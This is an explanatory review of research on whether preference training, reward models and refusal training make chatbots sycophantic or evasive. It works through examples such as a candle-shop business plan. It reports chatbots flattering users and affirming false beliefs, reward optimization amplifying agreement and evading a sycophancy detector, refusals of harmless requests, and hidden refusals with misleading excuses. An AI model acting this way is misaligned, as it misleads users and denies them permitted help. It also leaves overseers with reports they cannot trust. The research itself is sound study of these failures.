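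Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in a dataset are right, raters may reward agreement for good reasons, but a model trained on their ratings could still learn a broader link between agreeing and earning a high score. The study doesn't test this, because the researchers examined raters' choices without training a model on them.

The exact sizes of the gaps also depend on the grader. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict on which answer was more agreeable, or whether the answers were tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. The gap was still positive in every dataset with all three graders, so the direction seems reliable. If the grading errors are mostly random, they make the gaps look smaller than they are.

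### Small differences in other datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a comparison by Myra Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected answers across four datasets. In three of the datasets, 38% of preferred answers to requests for advice emotionally validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones. In the fourth, hh-rlhf, the figures were 5% and 4%. Preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to accept the user's framing of the problem.

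Cheng's team also measured indirectness, meaning that an answer avoids giving direct guidance. In hh-rlhf, 47% of preferred answers were indirect, compared with 41% of rejected ones. For the advice requests in the other three datasets, the figures were 58% and 54%. Only this comparison reveals much about evasiveness, and it suggests that vague advice can be preferred even without a content filter. However, an indirect answer isn't necessarily evasive. If someone describes one argument and asks whether to leave their partner, a chatbot may have good reason not to give a direct instruction.

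In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three models whose developers have published their preference data. They recorded how each model's internal activity differs between agreeing and disagreeing with a user's stated opinion, then used that difference to measure how far chosen and rejected answers in the data leaned toward agreement. For all three models, chosen answers leaned slightly further toward agreement on average.

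The average difference for OLMo 3 was 0.020, while the averages for its individual training datasets ranged from about −0.10 to +0.17. The median difference was zero. Human raters may not have made all the choices behind these figures, because one part of OLMo 3's preference data is called "llm_judged," which suggests that a language model made the choices in that part.

All these studies find a lean toward agreement, but a small one. A later stage of training could still enlarge it.

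### Why a rater might choose the agreeable answer

Suppose a rater prefers the reply confirming that the candle shop will break even. There are at least five possible reasons:

- **Liking support:** The rater thinks that someone starting a business deserves encouragement.
- **Sharing the mistake:** The rater also forgets to subtract the rent.
- **Being unable to check:** The rater doubts that the shop can sell 200 candles a month but has no way to find out.
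- **Following instructions:** The developer has asked for the more helpful answer, and the rater takes that to mean the more encouraging one.
- **Judging one's own conversation:** The rater is the person who wants to open the shop.

The remedy depends on why a rater prefers agreement. Access to a search engine would help a rater who can't check the facts, but it would do little to change the ratings of one who enjoys the encouragement.

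The misconception experiment comes closest to testing whether raters struggle to check facts. Workers without internet access chose the correct reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder, as we would expect if they couldn't tell which reply was right. But Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group that could look things up. They also defined difficulty by how plausible each misconception was to Claude 2, and many people probably find the same ones plausible. A worker who chose the reply saying that the sun looks yellow from space may have been unable to check the claim, or may already have believed it. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking workers what they believed beforehand and letting half of them search the web, but they don't report doing either.

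There is better evidence that people like support. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted and preferred sycophantic models. Even one interaction with such a model left participants more convinced they were right and less willing to repair a conflict with another person. This makes the motive harder to identify, since someone who has become more convinced may choose the flattering answer because it now seems correct. The experiments also involved people receiving advice, whereas a paid rater reading about a stranger's quarrel has less reason to want comfort.

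In public preference data, raters preferred agreeable answers more strongly when the user seemed to want validation or was defensive about criticism. For valid claims in hh-rlhf, the gap was 19.3 points when the user seemed closed to criticism and 13.9 when the user welcomed it. Raters may have enjoyed the supportive answers more, but they may also have decided that support would better serve a user who plainly wanted it.

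Instructions to raters could explain some of the differences between datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people rating for Community Alignment, which was designed to study diverse values, may have thought more about values than Chatbot Arena voters, who may pick what they like. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in who the raters were and what users had written. Chatbot Arena, for example, has more invalid claims than hh-rlhf and many more users who seemed closed to criticism. To isolate the effect of instructions, researchers would have to give the same pairs of answers to similar raters with different instructions, and none of these studies did.

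These studies also don't test the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge their own conversations. The closest comparison is between Chatbot Arena, where voters judge answers to their own messages, and hh-rlhf, where Bhattacharjee and colleagues say paid workers play the user. If judging one's own conversation always increased the preference for agreement, Chatbot Arena should have the larger overall gap, but its gap is slightly smaller.

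Some detailed results fit the conjecture. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and only 3.4 in hh-rlhf. As the stakes rose from low to high, the gap in Chatbot Arena grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while in hh-rlhf it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people want agreement most when a question affects their own lives, while paid workers become more careful when a bad answer could hurt someone. Differences in the mix of users and claims could also produce this pattern.

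A better experiment would show the same two answers to the person who asked the question and to a stranger, and compare their choices. The result would be especially useful for interpreting the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT, where users judge answers to their own messages.

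## How can a small preference for agreement become a habit?

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won between 52% and 59% of the comparisons in the public preference data. Few people would consider a chatbot a flatterer if it only copied this slight preference. But RLHF trains a chatbot to earn high scores, not to copy raters' choices, and under some conditions this makes it give the more agreeable answer most of the time, even though raters preferred that answer only slightly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out those conditions mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

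### From comparisons to scores

Reward models commonly learn through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives every answer a score, r, and assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often raters choose one answer over the other:

P(raters prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the same function as in the analysis of hh-rlhf, so raters split evenly between replies with equal scores. Suppose the reply falsely confirming that the candle shop will break even scores 1.0 and the correction scores 0.5. With that difference of 0.5, raters choose the false confirmation about 62% of the time. A rate of 56%, which is roughly the most that matching the user's views could account for in hh-rlhf, would correspond to a difference of about 0.24.

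Training a reward model runs this calculation backwards, from the recorded choices to the scores.

### From scores to behavior

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores without moving too far from the model it started as. A setting called β controls the balance. Shapira and colleagues treat it as a measure of optimization pressure, since a larger β lets the chatbot move further from its starting point in pursuit of reward. If training finds the best possible balance, the result has an exact form:

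new probability of an answer = starting probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The starting model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning already, so it is not a base model.

Suppose the starting model confirms the candle seller's false claim 40% of the time and corrects it the other 60%. With β at 2, agreement gets a weight of 0.4 × e² (about 2.96) and correction gets 0.6 × e¹ (about 1.63). Agreement has 64% of the total weight, so the trained chatbot agrees 64% of the time. The table gives results for other values, including the smaller reward gap of 0.24 and a starting model that rarely makes the mistake.

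| Optimization pressure (β) | Starts at 40%, reward gap 0.5 | Starts at 40%, reward gap 0.24 | Starts at 2%, reward gap 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| 1 | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| 2 | 64% | 52% | 5% |
| 4 | 83% | 64% | 13% |

At β = 4 and a gap of 0.5, the chatbot agrees with the false claim 83% of the time, although raters chose the agreeing answer only 62% of the time. The raters' preference hasn't changed, but training has amplified its effect on the chatbot's answers.

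The last column shows that a model that is confident of the facts moves much less. At β = 2, its agreement rises by about 3 percentage points, compared with 24 for the unsure model. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same factor in both cases (about 2.7 at β = 2), and the confident model barely moves only because its odds started so low, so enough pressure would eventually make it agree too.

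These values of β don't correspond to any real training run. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

### When agreement grows and when it shrinks

The general result covers answers with many different scores. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false claim and 0 for one that corrects it. Then:

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × reward)) ÷ Z

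Cov stands for covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. We calculate it over the answers the starting model would give. Training increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers, with the highest rewards counting most. If agreeing answers are underrepresented, training makes the chatbot correct people more often.

When optimization is weak, Shapira and colleagues show that a simpler condition is enough. Agreement grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections:

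change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Here p is the starting rate of agreement. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.24 for the model that starts at 40% and about 0.02 for the one that starts at 2%, again because the second model is more confident.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average score than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are pleasant and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons. But in Bradley-Terry scores, a 60% win rate corresponds to +0.41 and a 1% win rate to −4.60, so the average agreeing answer scores about 0.09 less than a correction. Very weak optimization would therefore make this chatbot slightly less agreeable. Stronger optimization would make it agree more, because training can drop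 the fawning answers and keep the pleasant ones. At β = 1, agreement would rise from 40% to 47%.

A few outstanding corrections can make training reduce agreement, even when agreeing answers usually score higher. If every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5% score 3, agreement rises from 40% to 48% at β = 1 and then falls to 19% at β = 2. So win rates in preference data are evidence of whether training will make a chatbot agree more or less often, but they aren't conclusive.

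The mathematics also assumes unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can fit any pattern and training that reaches the exact optimum. It treats each prompt separately, but a real chatbot uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learns on one subject can affect its answers on another. For example, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that models became more likely to abandon correct answers under pressure after training on neutral preference data, depending on which model had written the answers in that data. A result like this can be explained without assuming that raters prefer agreement.

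### How often do reward models favor agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models meet the condition. In their prompts, the user either adds a mistaken guess to a factual question, such as "I think the answer is Yes" when asking whether muscle can turn into fat, or challenges the chatbot's first answer. The researchers generated 128 replies to each prompt, 64 with a system prompt to support the user's position and 64 with one to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the replies.

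The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The reward models favored correction on most prompts, about 60% to 70%, so the claim that RLHF rewards agreement is true of only a large minority of them. Where the reward models favored correction, the mathematics predicts that modest optimization makes a chatbot more willing to contradict the user.

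The 30% to 40% estimate has some weaknesses. The instructions that produced agreement may also have made the responses warmer or more assertive, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may reflect style rather than agreement. Some questions have no false belief to correct, such as one that asks the chatbot for its favorite color and suggests blue. The reward models were also small, at 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger private ones.

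Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them close to the best publicly available. They kept only questions where a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. Then they added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. The reward models switched to the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The top-ranked model on a leading benchmark did so 31% of the time.

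One of the five, from the Allen Institute for AI, favored the user's suggestion 58% of the time when it was wrong and 99.6% of the time when it was right. A chatbot trained with it would learn that following the user usually gets a higher score. The oldest of the five did worst on wrong suggestions, so newer training methods may have helped, but they haven't removed the problem.

In the same study, the reward models' accuracy at picking a correct answer over a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think." Optimizing against these reward models should therefore make a chatbot sound more certain on factual questions, so hedging there probably comes from somewhere else. Advice may work differently, since raters slightly favored indirect answers to those questions.

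### Does more optimization produce more agreement?

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to test the prediction. A model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The model's weights stay the same, and a larger N means more optimization pressure. Only the ranking matters, so even a tiny difference in score can have a large effect. In the candle-shop example, where every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the best of four answers would agree with the user unless all four were corrections. If 40% of the model's answers agreed with the user, 87% of the selected answers would.

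Shapira and colleagues divided their prompts by whether the reward model favored agreement or correction, then had a different model write ordinary answers to them. The reward model selected the best of N answers to each prompt. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward model favored it and fell on the others, as predicted. This is partly to be expected, since the same reward model defined the two groups and selected the answers. But the experiment also shows that a preference measured on scripted replies carries over to answers that the model wasn't told to slant.

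They also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, and the trained version agreed with users' mistakes more often across the full set of prompts. This could happen even if most prompts favor correction. The reward used in that training may have favored agreement more, or a minority of prompts may have outweighed the rest, because the size of each shift depends on the reward gap and on how unsure the model was. We can't determine which explanation is right by comparing two models.

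A broader comparison suggests that the effect is often modest. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 before and after each model's training on preference data. Sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. The increases averaged 4.2 percentage points. The largest was for Tülu 3, whose agreement with users' stated opinions rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. The chosen answers in all three models' preference data leaned toward agreement, so such a lean doesn't guarantee that training will make a model more sycophantic.

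These models learned directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the results aren't an exact test of the theory. But they are evidence against the idea that preference training makes a previously frank model flatter people. The scores were already high before this stage, mostly because of earlier training.

### Penalizing agreement

If the reward is tilted, an obvious repair is to subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward of an answer that agrees with a false claim by an amount λ:

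corrected reward = reward − λ, if the user's claim is false and the answer agrees with it

They also derive the value of λ that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt:

λ = (1 ÷ β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its corrections. In the candle-shop example, λ is 0.5 for every β. This lowers the reward for agreement from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as for correction, and the chatbot keeps agreeing 40% of the time.

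The penalty keeps RLHF from making the problem worse, but it doesn't reduce the original 40%. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty changes the trained chatbot the least of all the ways to prevent an increase. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a version with a single λ for all false claims. This version would prevent an increase on average but still allow one on the most strongly tilted prompts.

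Training must include a way to determine whether the user's claim is false, because otherwise the penalty would also apply when the chatbot agrees with people who are right. It must also include a detector that recognizes agreement, even when it is implicit, as when a chatbot skips the candle seller's arithmetic and starts suggesting names for the shop.

A detector that misses some agreement can do more damage than its error rate suggests. Suppose it misses one agreeing answer in five, so that before training 32% of answers agree detectably, 8% agree undetectably and 60% correct the user. With β at 4 and a penalty of 0.5, the undetected answers keep their full reward of 1.0 and grow from 8% to 39% of the total. Overall agreement rises from 40% to 60%, which is still better than the 83% reached without a penalty. But detected agreement falls from 32% to 21%, so a developer who relied on the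 detector would think that agreement had fallen.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, produced a similar shift in a real training run. They penalized long answers, and the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model also became more confident and less accurate. Its score on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, the same training didn't change the model's confidence or accuracy. The researchers then reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out a similar side effect.

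Penalizing agreement might also make answers longer, and penalizing length might make them more agreeable. Lamparth and colleagues examined eight models' replies to people who had described their own bad behavior, and found that replies endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the length penalty in their experiment had no clear effect on sycophancy.

Fein and colleagues tried a different repair, which was to find a direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to a bias and remove it. This reduced biases involving length, uncertainty and the order of answers. But it couldn't reduce support for users' wrong suggestions without reducing support for right ones or causing other problems. The reward models apparently encode "the user said this" in much the same way whether or not the user is correct, so a penalty on agreement needs separate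 information about the facts.

### How well do penalties work in practice?

Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their penalty, so its benefits over cruder methods remain theoretical. They rely on an earlier test in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a small classifier to recognize sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They combined the classifier's score with the ordinary reward, and selecting the best of N answers by the combined score reduced sycophancy. This shows that a penalty can work when it is used only to choose among answers a model already gives. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because training can push the model toward answers that the classifier scores wrongly.

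*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) adds a penalty for agreement to reinforcement learning, along with separate rewards for following the evidence and for holding a position under pressure. The penalty covers both flattery and hedging, so a developer who used it would need to measure each separately afterwards to know which had changed.

In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues report the most informative test involving training. They turned Anthropic's published principles for Claude into 329 criteria, had AI models rank answers by those principles, and estimated the weight of each of 89 relevant criteria in the rankings. An ordinary reward model produces only a single score, but these weights show how much sycophancy raises or lowers it.

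One way to detect sycophancy doesn't require knowing who is right. A grader compares the chatbot's answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance differs, the opinion probably caused the difference.

To test the repair, the researchers asked models to rate texts on a five-point scale after the user said they liked or disliked each one. They increased the penalty on sycophancy, selected the highest-scoring answers from a fixed pool and fine-tuned three models on those answers. In all three, the difference between the ratings of liked and disliked texts shrank substantially. It also shrank for arguments, which the training had left out. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

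This is good evidence that changing the reward can change a chatbot's behavior, but it doesn't fully test Shapira and colleagues' proposal. Gaebler and colleagues chose their penalties by hand, and because they used a fixed pool of answers, the models had little chance to find new ones that the grader would mistakenly score highly.

### Can preference comparisons be repaired at all?

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that patching the reward doesn't address the underlying problem. When raters answer "which is better?", they combine accuracy, tone, detail and other qualities into one choice, and the right balance depends on who is asking and why. Agreement with the user is a simple feature that correlates with seeming better, so it remains in the comparison data when subtler qualities are lost. On this view, no number of comparisons can fix the problem. Cheng proposes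 training models mainly on what is wrong with an answer, because errors such as false statements and contradictions can be checked separately, and each new prohibition narrows what the model can say.

Cheng is right that more of the same data won't help. Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, since the tilt toward agreement they describe appears even with unlimited comparisons. But different comparisons might still help. The preference for agreeable answers almost vanished in Community Alignment, and on most of Shapira and colleagues' prompts, reward models trained on human comparisons already favored correction.

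Further training can also reduce the biases a reward model learns from comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports fine-tuning reward models on rewritten answers designed to counter specific biases. Training on three biases at once reduced the models' departures from human preferences by 3.6% for length, 15.1% for jargon and 17.9% for vagueness, with a loss of about 0.9% on a general benchmark. That combined training didn't cover flattery, which may be harder to fix.

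Cheng's main example of the alternative is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model critique and revise answers according to written principles. Citing Sharma and colleagues, Cheng claims that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But in that study's "Are you sure?" test, Claude 1.3 backed down far more often than GPT-4.

Newer experiments also show that AI judges applying written principles can reward agreement. Gaebler and colleagues used principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy, but when Google's Gemma 3 ranked answers by them, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS, so the result depends on which model ranks the answers.

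To study this effect during training, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers then trained a small Llama model under each set of instructions, and again under instructions that favored the opposite of each value.

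After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately only 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. For supportiveness alone, it reached almost 6 points. The small preference grew with optimization, much as the mathematics describes, and no human rater made any of the choices. However, the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values produced effects in both directions.

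Shapira and colleagues' penalty is a prohibition added to a reward shaped by raters' preferences. Cheng also allows for combining the two, conceding that helpfulness and tone may still require learning from preferences. Prohibitions aren't enough on their own because they don't rule out evasive answers. A chatbot trained only to avoid errors could tell every candle seller who asked that many factors decide whether a small shop succeeds, since that answer contains no false statement, contradicts nothing and flatters nobody.

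## Do content filters and refusal training make chatbots evasive or flattering?

Refusal training consists largely of prohibitions, so it is reasonable to suspect that it makes chatbots evasive. A supporter of the filter theory could extend this argument to flattery. Companies fear headlines about harmful or insulting answers, so they train chatbots to avoid such answers and add filters to catch what the training misses. Caution learned from dangerous questions can then spread to ordinary ones. Telling people that their plan will fail is more likely to offend them than a compliment or a vague remark, so a chatbot that has learned to avoid giving offense might give the candle seller a vague answer or simply praise the idea.

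This argument combines three claims: filters change what users see, refusal training makes answers evasive, and filters or refusal training make answers flattering. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

### What a separate filter can do

Filters change what users see. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, report that ChatGPT appears to combine a GPT model with a separate filter. OpenAI also offers such a filter to outside developers, so the researchers could test it on its own with 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues. It flagged 2.4% of the articles, and violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content. One flagged article described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter, so the filter evidently reacts to mentions of violence in ordinary biography and history.

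A filter like this can add a compliment to the candle seller's answer only if somebody has written one into its replacement text, but it could make a chatbot seem more agreeable by removing criticism. Suppose 60 of 100 answers praise a plan and 40 criticize it. If the filter blocked half of the critical ones, 75% of the answers users saw would be praise. But OpenAI's filter looks for content such as violence, sexual material, hate, harassment and self-harm, and a remark about unpaid rent fits none of these categories. Users would probably also notice that a fifth of their answers were missing.

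### Why refusal training is not a filter

Refusal training could affect ordinary answers in ways that a separate filter can't. Lin lists the idea that a language model has a neutral core under a removable filter as one of six common misconceptions. Pretraining already gives the model the norms, omissions and biases of its training text, so there is no neutral core. But the idea is partly true, since separate filters exist and operators can sometimes switch them off without any retraining.

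If training has changed the chatbot's weights, there may be no frank answer for a filter to hide, though someone who holds the misconception may imagine one. But Lin's correction makes one part of the filter theory more plausible, because training on refusals can unintentionally affect how the chatbot responds to questions that nobody meant to restrict.

Outsiders have compared DeepSeek-R1 with and without the company's filters and found that some of the censorship is in the model's weights. Lin reports that political questions in the official app produce refusals or answers that follow the Chinese government's line. When a question mixes ordinary and politically sensitive parts, the model may stop reasoning step by step once it reaches the sensitive part.

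Dai, Lurie and colleagues tested a related model, DeepSeek-V3, through the company's API. They asked it to repeat articles on topics heavily censored in China, and it refused about 31% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Some refusals were error codes with the message "Content Exists Risk," which suggests a separate filter, and others were ordinary sentences. When the researchers asked for a text about Taiwan, they instead received one calling the island an "inalienable part of China." That response could have come from the model's weights or from a filter.

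A company can change what a chatbot says as well as whether it answers. But an answer that supports the government's view isn't flattery, because it does so whatever the user believes. To make a chatbot flattering, training would have to favor whichever view the user holds.

Outsiders can do a limited version of this comparison for OpenAI. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate when asked to repeat articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while the separate filter and GPT-5 showed no such increase. The change probably came from the model or from hidden instructions to it. OpenAI had announced nothing, so users who got these refusals could not have known the cause.

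### How harmlessness training made an assistant evasive

Anthropic found early on that safety training could make an assistant unhelpful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes models that became much less useful during RLHF. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model could score well on hostile prompts just by recognizing a harmful request and replying with something like "I can't answer that," which is probably easier to learn than being helpful.

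Training pushed the model's harmlessness scores to the high end of those in the comparison data. Anthropic partly solved this problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts. Strong optimization can similarly exaggerate a preference for agreement.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) attributes the evasiveness to crowd-workers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. The resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and it could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after a single objectionable message. This fits the filter theory well, because the assistant remained cautious even when later messages may not have called for caution.

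However, Anthropic used "evasive" for stock refusals as well as vague answers, so the two papers are better evidence that harmlessness training can make a model refuse too often than that it makes a model hedge. They also describe models from 2022, and Anthropic was already trying to build an assistant that would engage with harmful requests and explain its objections.

Refusals now look more like what Anthropic wanted. In the 2026 tests by Li, Wang and colleagues, 70% of refusals included an ethical reason, as did 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's. These refusals were responses to plainly harmful requests, so they aren't evidence of how the same models handle harmless questions on touchy subjects.

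### Refusing harmless requests

The same pull toward refusal appears in reward models. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the helpfulness section of the hh-rlhf dataset, the harmlessness section, or both. They then checked whether each model gave the better of two answers the higher score.

Reward models trained only on harmlessness data correctly preferred a refusal 99% of the time when the request called for one. But when a harmless request only sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, they preferred a proper answer to a refusal only 6% of the time. Developers don't normally train assistants on harmlessness data alone, but the result shows that such data pushes models toward refusal.

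Finished chatbots refuse harmless material far less often. Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked several models to repeat the Wikipedia articles, and by September 2025 GPT-4.1 was refusing 3.9% of these requests and GPT-5 1.2%. Safety may not explain all of these cases. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in almost 70% of its refusals, even though the researchers had already retried with a shorter version.

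GPT-4.1 described an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long and complex to repeat in full, but the researchers recorded it repeating longer articles more than 380 times, which makes the length excuse hard to believe. A chatbot's stated reason for refusing is weak evidence of the real cause. Users may blame safety rules for a technical limit, or accept a technical excuse when the chatbot refused because of the subject.

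### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a change in its safety training intended to reduce unnecessary refusals. Its earlier training had taught models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either comply fully or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, say this works badly when a request could serve either a good or a bad purpose. The new method judges the answer instead of the request, using this formula:

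reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. OpenAI's rules allow a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not detailed instructions. The scores below are invented to show how the formula treats different answers.

| Answer to a question about car theft | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
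| A remark that many factors affect car crime | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| A clear overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The formula discourages vague answers and refusals, provided the grader recognizes vague answers as unhelpful. A chatbot can also earn a high helpfulness score by openly explaining a refusal and suggesting useful alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues compared the method with refusal training by building two versions of a model that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, the new version's safe answers were more helpful by an average of more than one point on a four-point scale. The gains on harmless and ambiguous prompts were small. Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts and found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version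 30% of the time. They judged the two about equally safe.

This is the best causal evidence that safety training affects how fully a chatbot answers. It also shows that the effect depends on the kind of training, so a company can reduce unhelpful answers without giving up safety. However, the scale measures helpfulness rather than evasiveness, and it doesn't distinguish partial answers presented as partial from those presented as complete.

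In OpenAI's main example of a safe completion, a user asks about setting off fireworks, and GPT-5 says that it can't give detailed instructions before offering general guidance. Dai, Lurie and colleagues found that models did not always disclose their limits this way. In some replies, the model agreed to repeat a text and then stopped partway through. In others, it offered a "neutral" summary or a version with passages removed. The researchers call these strategies deceptive, which seems fair when the model leaves out material without saying so, but too harsh when it says that it will only summarize.

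The researchers' refusal rates exclude hidden refusals, in which a model avoids the task without saying so. The drop from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 may therefore partly reflect a change in how models withhold text. But hidden refusals predate safe completions. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the article on abortion 100 times, it refused openly 88 times and gave hidden refusals 12 times. They report no overall rate of hidden refusals for either model, so we can't tell whether GPT-5 is more evasive.

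### People prefer the vaguer refusal

Users themselves may reward evasive answers. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 Americans rated 3,840 responses to requests, such as one for classic jokes. The researchers paired the requests with either an innocent motive, such as compiling a coffee-table book, or a malicious one, such as adapting the jokes to offend people.

Participants liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. Among the responses that withheld something, they preferred partial compliance, the evasive option, which caused less than half as much negative reaction as a flat refusal. Reactions to explaining the refusal or suggesting a safer topic fell in between.

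A chatbot could therefore learn to be evasive from safety rules and user ratings together. The rules forbid the full answer, and users give the highest ratings to the substitute that feels least like a refusal. If so, safety rules are only partly responsible for a vague answer, because they would also have allowed the chatbot to refuse openly.

The reward models in the study, however, often scored partial compliance lowest of all the ways to refuse. The nine chatbots tested also used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. This may protect somewhat against evasiveness, but the study covered only a few public reward models, and companies could be using quite different ones.

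The ratings are limited because GPT-4o wrote all the responses in advance, each conversation lasted one turn, and participants were acting out a motive. People who really needed the information might be less forgiving when they discovered that part of it was missing.

### Can refusal training make a chatbot flatter people?

There is much less evidence for the claim about flattery. Sharma and colleagues examined only the helpfulness section of the hh-rlhf dataset and found that raters favored answers matching the user's views. A preference for agreement can therefore arise without refusal data. Refusal training might still strengthen that preference, either because developers combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward or because raters prefer a gentle tone.

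A frank answer about the candle shop and a flattering one are both safe, so each gets a safety score of 1 in OpenAI's formula, and the combined reward depends entirely on helpfulness. The safety score could favor flattery only if the grader treated blunt criticism as slightly unsafe. A chatbot might also learn to be gentle on sensitive subjects and carry the habit over to business plans.

Tanwar and Atanasova provide a rough test of what happens when a reward model learns from both kinds of data. In some of their answer pairs, one answer looked helpful but was misleading or poor. The table shows how often each type of reward model scored the better answer higher. The last column averages the results from four sets of such pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

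| Training data | Ordinary pairs | Pairs with an attractive but worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 87% | 27% |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 88% | 27% |
| Harmlessness only | 18% | 67% |

The reward models trained on helpfulness data usually gave the attractive but worse answer a higher score, and adding harmlessness data made no difference. Tanwar and Atanasova think harmlessness training makes a reward model less prone to this error, because the models trained only on harmlessness data did best on the difficult pairs. But those models chose the better answer in only 18% of ordinary pairs. They may simply have given low scores to any answer that looked helpful, which works only when that answer is the worse one.

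Tanwar and Atanasova found that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did no worse on the difficult pairs than those trained only on helpfulness. If harmlessness data encouraged superficially pleasing answers, the combined models should have done worse. This evidence is indirect, because the study tested small reward models rather than chatbots, and a superficially pleasing answer isn't necessarily a flattering one.

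The argument about tone has better, though partial, support. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to respond more warmly. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They were also more likely to support users' false beliefs, particularly when the user sounded sad. If refusal training made chatbots warmer, it could also make them more sycophantic.

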